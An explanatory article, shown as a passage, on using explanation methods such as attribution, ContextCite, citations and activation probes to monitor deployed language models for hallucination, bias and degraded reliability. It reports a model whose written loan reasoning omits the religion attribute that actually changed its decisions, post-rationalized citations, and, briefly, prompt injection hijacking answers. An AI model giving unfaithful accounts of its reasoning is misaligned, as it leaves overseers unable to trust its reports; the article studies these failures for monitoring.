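# Explanation methods as monitors of generative AI in production: bias, hallucination and reliability

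## What operators need to detect, and what explanations offer

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, choosing each based on all the tokens before it. Companies and public bodies use LLMs to answer customers, summarise documents and help decide applications. The operator is the organisation or team that runs a model for its users, whether it built the model or rents it, and it has to notice when the model fails. Release evaluation tests a model before it goes into use. Monitoring measures a system's behaviour afterwards, on real traffic.

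Explanation methods report why a model produced an output, or what it represented internally while doing so. They could help with monitoring if their reports change when an answer is bad, and do so reliably enough for an operator to act on them.

### Three failures

A hallucination is output that the model states as fact but that is false or unsupported by the material given to the model. The clearest example is an invented citation, in which a researcher asks for references and the model returns a plausible title and authors for a paper that does not exist. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They estimated that 146,932 invented citations would enter four large collections in 2025 if the trend up to August continued through December.

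Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited papers from five major conferences and found that only 35% define hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They would exclude an answer such as "I am not sure, but maybe...", because the hedge warns the reader to check. The choice of definition affects which detectors look good, as shown below.

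Bias is a systematic change in a model's decisions caused by an attribute of the input. The change may or may not be unfair. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4 pairs of loan applications with identical finances but different sentences about the applicant's religion. Across 2,500 inputs, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it rejected one application and approved the other. In its written reasoning, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the approval.

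Reliability fails when a service starts giving worse answers than it used to. Answers can change even when the model doesn't, for example when an operator updates its serving software and the new version groups requests differently or spreads them over other chips. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, shows that responses can change with the number of requests in a batch and the number and version of the graphics chips (GPUs). The effect is greatest in models that reason at length, because a small rounding difference in an early token can change the rest of the reasoning and the accuracy of the result.

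An operator needs different evidence to detect each failure. A false citation appears in a single answer, and a person can find it by checking a good library catalogue. The loan bias shows only when someone compares matched cases, because each rejection comes with a plausible reason. Degradation is a change in a rate over time, so an operator needs earlier measurements to detect it.

### Why generated text is hard to monitor

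Before LLMs, most monitoring practice in machine learning developed around predictive models. A credit-scoring model, for example, outputs a probability of default, and the borrower later either repays or defaults. The operator has to wait for these outcomes, but can then compare them directly with the predictions and compute an error rate.

Operators of text generators have no such comparison. Two good answers to the same question may have hardly a sentence in common, and a long answer may contain thirty claims, one of them false. To count hallucinations, somebody must extract the claims, find evidence for each and judge it. Zhao and colleagues chose citations because checking whether a cited work exists is about the easiest way there is to verify a claim. Even so, they needed two bibliographic databases, an LLM to filter out strings that were not academic references, a second round of matching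 and a Google Scholar lookup, and some genuine references still failed to match. They therefore counted how far the rate of unmatched references rose above its level before LLMs came into wide use, rather than labelling individual citations as invented. This works for measuring the scientific literature as a whole, but an operator can't use it to decide about the answer now on a customer's screen.

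The same prompt can also yield different outputs. Most services deliberately add some randomness when choosing tokens, controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so its output should be the same every time. But Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports 80 distinct answers from 1,000 runs of an open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0 with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

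The answers vary because a server processes many users' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy it is. Batch size affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two nearly equal tokens the model picks. With arithmetic routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. A test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds with an improved version of them, compared with 26 seconds with the standard ones. An operator who uses the standard routines may be unable to reproduce a customer's complaint, and needs many runs per prompt to tell a real decline from ordinary variation.

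### What NIST found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has gathered such difficulties from the people who face them. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a document that NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, define monitoring broadly: any type of measurement, possibly continuous, once a system is in at least partial working operation. They sort it into six categories:

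| Category | Question for the operator |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs good? |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? |
| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant laws and rules? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? |

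Hallucination and degradation fit mainly under functionality. Bias has no category of its own, but the one for large-scale impacts includes a workshop participant's question about whether certain groups suffer more of the adverse events.

AI 800-4 draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. Rao and colleagues put attendance at over 250, but their figures for the three workshops add up to 216. Staff took notes and made no recordings, so the participants' remarks are near-verbatim at best. These sources make the document a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it does not test any monitoring method, and it describes validated methods and best practices as still "nascent". The complaints about functionality are missing reference answers and performance baselines, and trouble detecting drift, meaning a gradual change in the data or in performance.

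Rao and colleagues discuss explanation methods only briefly. In a passage on how little operators can see of a model's properties, they cite a "growing consensus" that rigorous evaluation needs access to model internals. They also cite early promise in monitoring models' written reasoning, and quote a participant who wanted more thought about "explainability of behavior". They do not compare explanation methods or say which an operator should use.

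### Four kinds of explanation

Attribution scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. One method is to remove or replace a word and measure how much the output changes, which requires only the ability to query the model many times. Another is to calculate how sensitive the output is to each word, which requires access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training).

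Cited sources come from systems that retrieve documents, give them to the model and have it cite the passages its answer is based on. Anyone with the documents and the answer can check whether a cited passage supports the claim.

Written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes before its answer. Of the explanation methods, using it requires the least access to the model, provided that the model's host supplies the full reasoning text.

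The remaining kind reads the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token it reads or writes. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, count lack of access to a model's internals among the main barriers to practical use, because most interpretability methods require weights and activations, and the most powerful models are often proprietary. A company that rents such a model through a web interface can't read its activations unless the provider supplies them.

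The simplest tool for reading activations is a probe, a small classifier that detects one property. Its basic form is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, often several thousand numbers long. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight from the list w, adds up the products and adds a constant b. (Textbooks call b the "bias", which is unrelated to biased decisions.) The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts the total z into a value between 0 and 1. For example, 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88 and −2 becomes about 0.12. To build a hallucination probe, engineers collect answers that people or a stronger system have marked as true or false, record the activations, and adjust w and b until p is high for the false answers. The operator then picks a threshold above which p counts as a flag. Running the probe adds almost no computation because the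 model has already computed h.

A probe's weak point is its training set. The probe learns whatever separates the true examples from the false ones, which may be falsehood itself or a topic or style that happened to accompany it in that set. It can then fail under distribution shift, when the data in use differ from the training data.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that finds features in h without being given a property to look for. It learns to rewrite h as a much longer list of features, nearly all zero for any given token, and to rebuild h from the few that are active. People or another LLM then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it, for example "legal citation" or "expression of doubt". This gives many features, but not all, a usable name, and each name is a guess about what the feature does.

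With any of the four, an operator has to ask how faithful the explanation is, meaning how closely it reflects what caused the output. A passage can support an answer that the model produced from memory. In the loan experiment, the experimenters changed only religion between versions, but the reasoning gave religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was weighing debt.

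### Alarm, diagnosis and justification

How much faithfulness matters depends on how the operator uses the signal. It matters very little for an alarm, because the signal only has to rise when answers are bad. If a probe fires on invented citations because of some incidental pattern in how the model writes them, it still works as an alarm for as long as that pattern persists.

Diagnosis means finding the cause so that someone can repair it, for instance an outdated document index, a badly worded instruction or a change of hardware. A signal that merely accompanies the errors can send engineers to the wrong component. Orgad and colleagues see the special promise of interpretability here, since standard evaluations detect failures but cannot explain where they come from. Little of the existing work on hallucination is of this kind. *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey from August 2026, finds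 that *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026)

 mostly meet with checks on the finished output, and that few methods diagnose the internal mechanisms responsible.

Justification means giving someone else reasons for an output. It too requires a faithful explanation, in terms that the person can use. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a radiologist, who needs to know whether an AI-assisted diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features and would not be helped by a list of pixels. The loan reasoning fails badly as justification because, although it is fluent and uses the bank's own vocabulary, it leaves out the attribute that changed the decision.

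### The arithmetic of rare errors

Papers on detectors usually report AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random bad answer above a random good one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. An operator, though, has to set a threshold and deal with the answers it flags. Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of good answers that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are bad, and it depends heavily on how common bad answers are.

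Take a service that gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 1% are seriously wrong, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously wrong | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Acceptable | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flags, 9,000 are correct, a precision of about 15%. At two minutes a flag, reviewers would spend 1,950 hours, most of them on answers with nothing seriously wrong. Yet a detector with these rates would normally have an AUROC above 0.92, which looks excellent in a paper. To make half the flags correct at the same recall, the engineers would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.9%.

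The 1% is an assumption, and real rates depend heavily on where the operator measures. Zhao and colleagues estimated that between 0.21% and 1.91% of references in the four collections in August 2025 were invented, after authors had had a chance to remove them. In the experiments they cite, researchers asked models directly for references, and between 19.9% and 91.4% were invented. The same detector would have high precision on these raw answers but poor precision on the finished papers.

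A detector with low precision can still be useful for watching trends. If serious errors doubled to 2%, flags would rise from 58,500 to 67,000 on a million answers, which is too large a rise to be chance. But flags would rise by the same amount with no new errors if the false-positive rate went from 5% to just under 5.9%, and a change in what users ask about could easily cause that. Somebody therefore still has to read a sample of the flags to find out why they increased.

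### What an explanation has to beat

Orgad and colleagues want interpretability methods to outperform standard baselines before they count as successes. Monitoring has four obvious baselines, and an operator can use most of them without access to the model's internals.

Output confidence, which may be the probability the model gave its own tokens or uncertainty that it states, is the easiest signal to obtain. Kim and colleagues re-tested 14 hallucination methods on two LLMs and found that the detectors flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors. A detector can therefore score well by catching answers that the model already marks as uncertain. For confident errors that no rewording of the question corrected, internal signals were more informative than output signals. This is decent evidence for reading activations, at least for that kind of error.

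An LLM judge is a language model instructed to grade another model's inputs or outputs. It can grade open-ended text and explain its grades, but every check requires another model call, and without a reference answer the judge may make the same mistake as the model it is grading.

Fact-checking by search brings in outside evidence, and citations are hard to check without it. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of ten commercial models, describes invented references as "nearly indistinguishable from legitimate citations without independent verification". However, search is slower than a probe, and it helps little with claims about a customer's own account or with biased decisions that contain no false statement.

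User reports cost the operator little but arrive late. Participants in the NIST workshops expected only unhappy users to answer pop-up surveys. Users also have to recognise the error, and even specialists often miss one. Zhao and colleagues traced invented references from preprints on the biology server bioRxiv to the published articles and found that 85.3% remained. A rejected loan applicant is even less able to recognise an error, because the applicant never sees what the model would have decided if the sentence about religion had been different.

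## Attribution scores: Amazon's drift alarm and the tracing of cited sources

Operators of predictive models used attribution for monitoring before LLMs came into wide use. In December 2020 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, added an attribution alarm to SageMaker, its platform for building and running machine-learning models. Computing attributions requires only the model and its inputs, so a lender can do it on the day of a loan application, without waiting to see whether the borrower repays. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a change in attribution as a possible early sign of falling accuracy. This is what they hoped for as designers of the system, and their paper has little evidence for or against it.

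### How SHAP divides up a prediction

A predictive model takes a fixed list of inputs, or features, such as an applicant's income, debt and years in the current job. The alarm scores these features with SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payout is the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output for a baseline, such as an average applicant.

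Suppose a model gives the average applicant a 20% risk of default. Using one applicant's real income and leaving everything else average raises the risk to 30%. Using only her real debt raises it to 50%, and using both raises it to 70%. If income goes in first, it adds 10 points and debt then adds 40. If debt goes in first, it adds 30 points and income then adds 20. SHAP averages over the two orders, so income gets 15 points and debt gets 35, which together make up the 50-point difference.

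For n features the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's real values and the rest have baseline values, so the second bracket is how much the output changes when feature i also gets its real value. The first bracket is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. With twenty features there are over half a million such sets for each feature, so the software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

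### The drift alarm

The calculation behind the alarm appears in AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production*. The operator first computes SHAP scores on the training data and aggregates them into one score per feature. A scheduled job later does the same with live traffic. The job sorts the features by their live scores, then adds up their *training* scores in that live order, with less weight for lower positions:

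DCG = Σ a(f′ᵢ) / log₂(i + 1)

Here f′ᵢ is the feature in position i of the live ranking and a(f′ᵢ) is its score in training. The score counts in full in the first position, 63% in the second, 50% in the third and 43% in the fourth. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which search engineers also use to grade lists of results, is DCG divided by the value it would have in the training order. NDCG is 1 if the ranking has not changed, and SageMaker raises an alert if it falls below 0.90.

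Take a model with four features whose training scores are 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. In the training order, DCG is 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.63 + 0.15 × 0.50 + 0.05 × 0.43, or about 0.786. Other live orders give these results:

| Live order of the features | DCG | NDCG | Alert? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second, third, fourth | 0.786 | 1.00 | No |
| Second, first, third, fourth | 0.712 | 0.91 | No |
| Third, first, second, fourth | 0.637 | 0.81 | Yes |
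| First, fourth, second, third | 0.746 | 0.95 | No |
| Fourth, third, second, first | 0.510 | 0.65 | Yes |

Even a complete reversal of the feature order gives a score of 0.65, so the usable range is much narrower than the nominal 0 to 1. In AWS's example, a college-admissions model with three features in reverse order, the score is 0.69.

In the fourth row, suppose the fourth feature is a loan applicant's postcode, which had almost no influence in training. It can become the second most influential feature on live traffic without triggering an alert, because the formula weights each feature by its influence in training. Postcodes can stand in for ethnicity, so the alarm can miss ethnic bias in lending decisions.

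The formula also uses only the order of the live scores. If the first feature's share of the total rose from 0.50 to 0.90 and the order stayed the same, NDCG would still be 1. If the top two features had almost equal live scores, they could swap places by chance from week to week, and each swap would move this model's NDCG from 1.00 to 0.91.

An alert gives an engineer little information. The monitoring job logs one combined score for each outcome the model predicts, without identifying any feature, according to AWS's *Model Feature Attribution Drift Violations*. In a typical entry, the score is 0.76 against a threshold of 0.9. To find out which features' attributions changed, the engineer has to look up the individual SHAP scores, which the job publishes separately (AWS, *CloudWatch Metrics for Feature Drift Analysis*).

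### What a change in attribution can mean

SHAP scores depend only on the model, its inputs and the baseline, so if the model and baseline haven't changed, a new ranking means the inputs have. The service may have attracted a new kind of customer, or a data feed may have switched from feet to inches. Both are worth knowing about, but the model may be handling the new customers well.

The reverse case, in which the model fails and the alarm does not go off, is worse. Nigenda and colleagues describe a loan model trained on data from a period of higher interest rates. As rates fell, borrowers could afford larger loans on the same income, but the model still wrongly rejected them. The operator found this by comparing predictions with true outcomes. An attribution alarm would not have gone off if the applicants had looked the same as before, because the same model produces the same SHAP scores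 for the same inputs. The alarm can work before outcomes are known, but it misses every failure that only outcomes reveal.

It is hard to say how often the attribution-drift alarm catches a real decline or goes off falsely. Nigenda and colleagues tested SageMaker's separate alarm for bias. With about 2,000 records it was almost always right, and with about 200 it was right more than 80% of the time where the simulated bias was high or absent. For attribution drift, they offer only a chart showing how the importance of "no checking account" changes over time in a German credit dataset. Without a detection rate and a false-positive rate, an operator can't calculate what share of this alarm's alerts would be correct when real errors are rare.

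AWS closed Model Monitor, the service that runs the alarm, to new customers on 30 July 2026, though existing customers can still use it. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* directs everyone else to a set of open-source tools and lists attribution drift among the things they support. The guide explains how to replace the monitors for data quality, model quality and bias, but not the one for attribution.

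Research on older models had by then weakened the case for attribution as a way to find unknown faults. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers to rely on artefacts planted in the training images, such as a visible tag or a blurred background. They then tested whether explanations would expose the artefact to someone who, like an operator monitoring for unexpected faults, did not know what to look for. The explanations mostly failed, especially when the artefact was as inconspicuous as blur, and attribution sometimes pointed to an artefact in models that did not use it.

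Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) found a mathematical reason for such failures in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of the scores for each model. They proved that, for flexible models such as neural networks, these methods can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether a small rise in one feature would raise or lower the output.

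For example, if a model's only feature is income, and its output is 0.2 at the baseline income and 0.7 at the applicant's income, completeness requires a score of +0.5. The score is the same whether the output is still rising at the applicant's income or has peaked at 0.9 and is falling, in which case a slightly higher income would lower it. Bilodeau and colleagues advised deciding on the question first and then querying the model repeatedly to answer it. Testing the model on the paired loan applications that differ only in religion does this, and it needs no attribution method.

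### Why the alarm does not carry over to text

A credit model has the same features for every applicant, and the setup file in AWS's *Configure Parameters to Monitor Attribution Drift* has a place to list their names. But the fortieth word of a customer's prompt may be "refund" today and "the" tomorrow, so there is no feature ranking from training to compare with the live ranking.

The output is just as awkward, because each generated token is a separate prediction with its own attribution scores. A prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 300 produce a matrix of 300,000 numbers. *Interpreto* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a software library that computes attributions for both classifiers and text generators, and lets users select one output token to see which inputs influenced it. That works for an engineer who already suspects a particular word. But an alarm has to work before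 anyone suspects anything, and if an answer contains one false claim among thirty, nobody yet knows which tokens to select.

Attribution also takes a lot of computation. According to Poché and colleagues, an explanation usually takes 10 to 100 forward passes (runs of the model over a text) or 5 to 20 gradient computations. Explaining each of a million answers with a method that uses forward passes would therefore take at least 10 million extra passes. The number of passes need not grow with each output token, because one pass over an altered prompt gives new probabilities for all the tokens of a known answer, but methods that use gradients generally need a separate calculation for each token.

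Highlighting the words that influenced a prediction may not help explain a model's errors. Poché and colleagues describe a scenario in which a practitioner debugs a model that labels the emotion in a text. The words that attribution picks out look plausible, yet many predictions are wrong. The cause is that two data sources numbered the emotions differently, which highlighting could not have revealed. Another limitation, which Orgad and colleagues point out, is that many studies of LLMs' internal mechanisms look at the prediction of a single next token, while people use these models to generate many tokens.

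The method fits better where an LLM does the job of a predictive model, for instance when it reads a form with fixed fields and replies "approve" or "reject". The operator could blank out each field in turn and rank the effects. But an operator who is worried about one field can vary just that field, which takes less computation and, given Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, is safer.

Amazon's engineers, too, monitored free-form text without using attribution. In 2022 they converted each text to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and raised an alert when live texts differed too much, on average, from the training texts. For LLMs, AWS's 2026 replacement guide recommends grading outputs for safety, relevance and fluency.

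### ContextCite

Attribution is more manageable when the aim is to trace an answer to its source documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system answers from documents it retrieves. The passages change with every question, but there are few of them, and an operator might want to know which of them led to a given sentence.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, answer it by deleting text and measuring the effect. Their method has five steps:

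1. Split the retrieved text into parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose a random subset to keep, so that each sentence has an even chance of staying.
3. Give the model the shortened text with the same question, and calculate the probability that it would produce the original answer word for word. The model does not have to write a new answer.
4. Convert this probability p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)). Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, and log-odds have no limits, which suits a linear formula better.
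5. Repeat with other random subsets, then fit the formula below to the results.

log-odds ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here d is the number of sentences, vᵢ is 1 if sentence i was kept and 0 if it was removed, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's attribution score. LASSO fits the weights by minimising the prediction error plus a penalty on their total size, and this penalty pushes most of them to exactly zero.

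In one example, a model answers a question about the weather in Antarctica using a context of 98 sentences, and its answer depends mainly on two of them. Deleting one sentence at a time would take 98 passes, but ContextCite needed 32. Normally 32 measurements would be too few to determine 98 unknown weights, but they are enough here because nearly all the weights are zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a typical statement depends on only a handful of sentences, even in a long context.

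Random deletion also handles redundant sentences better. If two sentences give the same fact, deleting either one changes nothing because the model can use the other, so a method that removes one sentence at a time would score both at zero. Some random subsets lack both sentences. The probability then falls sharply, and the fitted formula divides the credit between the two.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two small open models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. A good method should find sentences whose removal makes the answer much less likely, and on this measure ContextCite matched or beat the alternatives with only 32 deletions. One alternative that needs little computation scores each sentence by its attention weights, which the model uses to combine information from earlier tokens. It came close to ContextCite on Llama but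 did poorly on Phi, so an operator who has tested it on one model can't assume it will work on another.

Two applications of ContextCite bear on monitoring. In the first, Llama-3-8B received the sentences that had most influenced its answer and judged whether the answer followed from them. Its "yes" probability separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than when it reread the whole context. The second application detects prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document hijack the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, but this figure covers only successful attacks. Every normal answer also has a most influential sentence, so a high score alone doesn't identify an attack, and a person or another system still has to read the sentence.

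The method works without the model's weights, but it needs the probability the model assigns to a text supplied by the operator, and not every company that rents a model can get that. At 32 extra passes per answer, it also takes too much compute for most services to run on all traffic. It makes more sense as a second step, for answers flagged by a check that needs less compute.

### Support and cause

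ContextCite measures whether a passage caused a claim, meaning that the model would have been much less likely to make the claim without it. The bracketed citations in most RAG products are only meant to show that a passage supports a claim, meaning that a careful reader could conclude the claim from it. A passage can cause a claim without supporting it, as when the model misreads the passage. It can also support a claim it didn't cause, if the model answers from its training and then cites a passage that happens to agree.

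Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term post-rationalization for when a model cites a source to support an answer it had already formed. They reported that up to 57% of citations lacked faithfulness, but Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, reran the experiment with a control that the original lacked and found much lower rates.

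Khan and Bhuyan first have a model answer a question from five passages, with one citation per sentence. They then copy four consecutive words from an answer sentence to the end of a passage that the answer did not cite, and ask again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. They added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited that summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages.

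For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, the citation moved to the doctored passage in 14.0%, 14.8% and 9.1% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles. On a fourth set, which uses web text, the rate was 2.9%.

The control is the same run without the pasted words. It matters a great deal in one variant of the test, in which Khan and Bhuyan pasted the words into a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, then counted any citation of that passage. The answers cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time with the pasted words. Without them, the rate was 100%, because the variant used only passages that were already cited. Khan and Bhuyan also criticise the original experiment for counting only cases in which the pasted words appeared in the new answer. In their own control runs, those words appeared 60% to 74% of the time with nothing pasted, because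 the model repeated itself. The original experiment also used a different and far larger model, so the gap between 57% and 14% has several possible causes.

Khan and Bhuyan's summary figure of one unfaithful citation in seven is safer to read as a measure of how easily citations follow matching words. A citation that did not change may still belong to an answer the model gave from memory, and the test would not detect this. The test may also overcount, because the doctored passage does contain part of the claim and a model that cites it is arguably following its instructions. Khan and Bhuyan raise this objection themselves but have not checked by hand how often it applies.

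Training for correct answers did not improve citation. The same test covered three search agents that other teams had trained from the same Qwen model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers. Two were indistinguishable from the original model, and the third was worse by 3.0 percentage points on the web questions. The experiment would probably have detected a change of seven points or more. The agents received fixed passages, although they had learned to run their own searches, so they might cite differently in normal use. Still, the reward never depended on which passage an agent cited, so there is no obvious reason why citation should have improved.

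In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found support for the same conclusion in a different model when they studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They ran the model twice on each question, once with a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. Then they copied the activations of one component from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between opening a citation bracket and ending the sentence. This technique, activation patching, identifies the components that a behaviour depends on.

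The decision to cite began early in the network, where the activations for "Uganda" in the question encoded that the same name had occurred in the document. Copying those activations was enough to restore or break the citation. The activations at the answer itself mattered less than van Dort and Heuss had expected for a model that cites what it used. When they amplified the relevant components by 20%, more than 90% of missing citations appeared, and the accuracy of the answers hardly changed.

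These were simple questions with one fact each. On questions that require several documents, amplifying the same components raised the share of answers with exactly the right citations only from 0.1% to 2.4%, so most of how the models cite sources on such questions remains unexplained. All of these measurements come from models far smaller than the leading ones of late 2026, so an operator should rerun the test on its own model before quoting a rate.

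Unfaithful citations may be tolerable for an operator who only wants an alarm, because if the passage supports the claim, the customer has a correct answer and a way to check it. But they can cause errors when the facts change. Suppose a tax adviser's chatbot gives this year's allowance from its training and cites a government page that agrees. Any check that the page supports the answer will pass. When the page changes next year, the model may keep giving the old figure because it never depended on the page. ContextCite could reveal this weakness beforehand, since deleting the page would leave the answer just as likely.

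The opposite mistake is to treat every claim missing from the documents as false. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues argue in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that existing methods often conflate truth with faithfulness to the retrieved text. A bank may want to block any statement its documents do not support, even a true one, but the same rule in a general search assistant would flag many correct answers.

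### What readers do with explanations and sources

Companies also show explanations to users, hoping they will catch errors. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They use "explanation" to mean the supporting details a chatbot gives with an answer, whether or not those details reflect how the model reached it. In a preliminary study with 16 people, several thought ChatGPT's details described how it had reached its answer, and one said, "I would think of the citation itself as an explanation."

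In the main experiment, each participant answered eight questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half came with an explanation, and half came with three links to real web pages, in every combination. Participants could follow the links but were not supposed to do their own searches, and they never learned whether their answers were right. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil.

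| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

The first row looks odd because the wrong answers to those questions tend to sound more plausible. Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, which is what an operator would want. In an earlier and much smaller experiment, Si and colleagues also found that LLM explanations increase reliance on wrong answers, but they did not test sources.

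Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but ignored them. Because participants chose whether to click, those who did may have been more careful to begin with, and even they got most of these questions wrong. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages. A link to an invented paper might well do harm by making the answer look better supported.

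Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. In the one on Brazil, the answer was "yes", but the figures gave Brazil 213 million of the continent's 430 million people, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83.3% of the consistent ones. The contradictions arose naturally in only three questions, so the questions themselves may explain some of the difference. If the effect holds up, operators should be wary of removing inconsistencies from a model's answers without also fixing the errors, because readers would lose one of the few clues they use.

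Whether to show explanations with the sources depends on how often the model is right. With Theta's 50% accuracy, participants were right 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both. If people reacted the same way to a better model, showing both would lead to more correct answers once the model was right more than about 57% of the time, a level that any product on sale should exceed. But more readers would be misled when the model was wrong. When Theta was wrong, 23.1% of participants answered correctly with both, compared with 31.8% with sources alone. A medical service might accept fewer correct answers overall to avoid misleading more readers in those cases.

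Kim and colleagues also recorded whether participants wanted to ask a follow-up question, which is about as close as the experiment comes to a user report. With an explanation alone, 28.2% wanted to ask one after a right answer and 27.6% after a wrong one, so counting follow-ups would not have helped an operator detect errors. With sources alone, 34.4% wanted to ask one after a right answer and 47.1% after a wrong one.

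## Probes that flag invented names, dates and citations

When a chatbot answers from its training alone, there are no retrieved passages to trace the answer to, and an invented citation looks much like a real one. The model's activations may still differ between the two. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect that difference at every token, so that software can highlight a doubtful name or date as the answer appears.

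These probes look for invented entities, such as people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. Most systems that check long answers check claims instead. A single sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches. Extracting claims also means rewording them, which breaks the link between a claim and the tokens the model produced. A claim is also often complete only at the end of its sentence, whereas an entity has a clear beginning and end in the text, so a detector can score it as it appears. The idea of labelling entities came from *HalluEntity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025), which found that scores based on individual token probabilities flag too many entities as invented.

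The drawback is that many errors are false claims about how real entities are related. The phrase "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" can be false even though the academy exists. Obeso and colleagues' labels cover the whole phrase in such cases, but other errors involve no invented name, date or number to label. For example, one of their sample answers overstates how safe lithium is during breastfeeding.

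### Labels from a model with web search

The researchers needed long answers with many invented details to train a probe. They started from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts for detailed factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, which they called LongFact++. Most of these cover narrow topics in fields such as law, medicine and history. The rest are requests for biographies, research summaries with references, or the facts of landmark US court cases. Every prompt ends with a request for as many specific names, dates and numbers as possible.

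Five open models answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with access to web search, then listed the entities in each answer and marked them "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". To count as supported, an entity had to be real and correct in its context. Obeso and colleagues treated both "Not Supported" and "Insufficient Information" as hallucinated, so the probe also learns to flag true details that Claude could not confirm.

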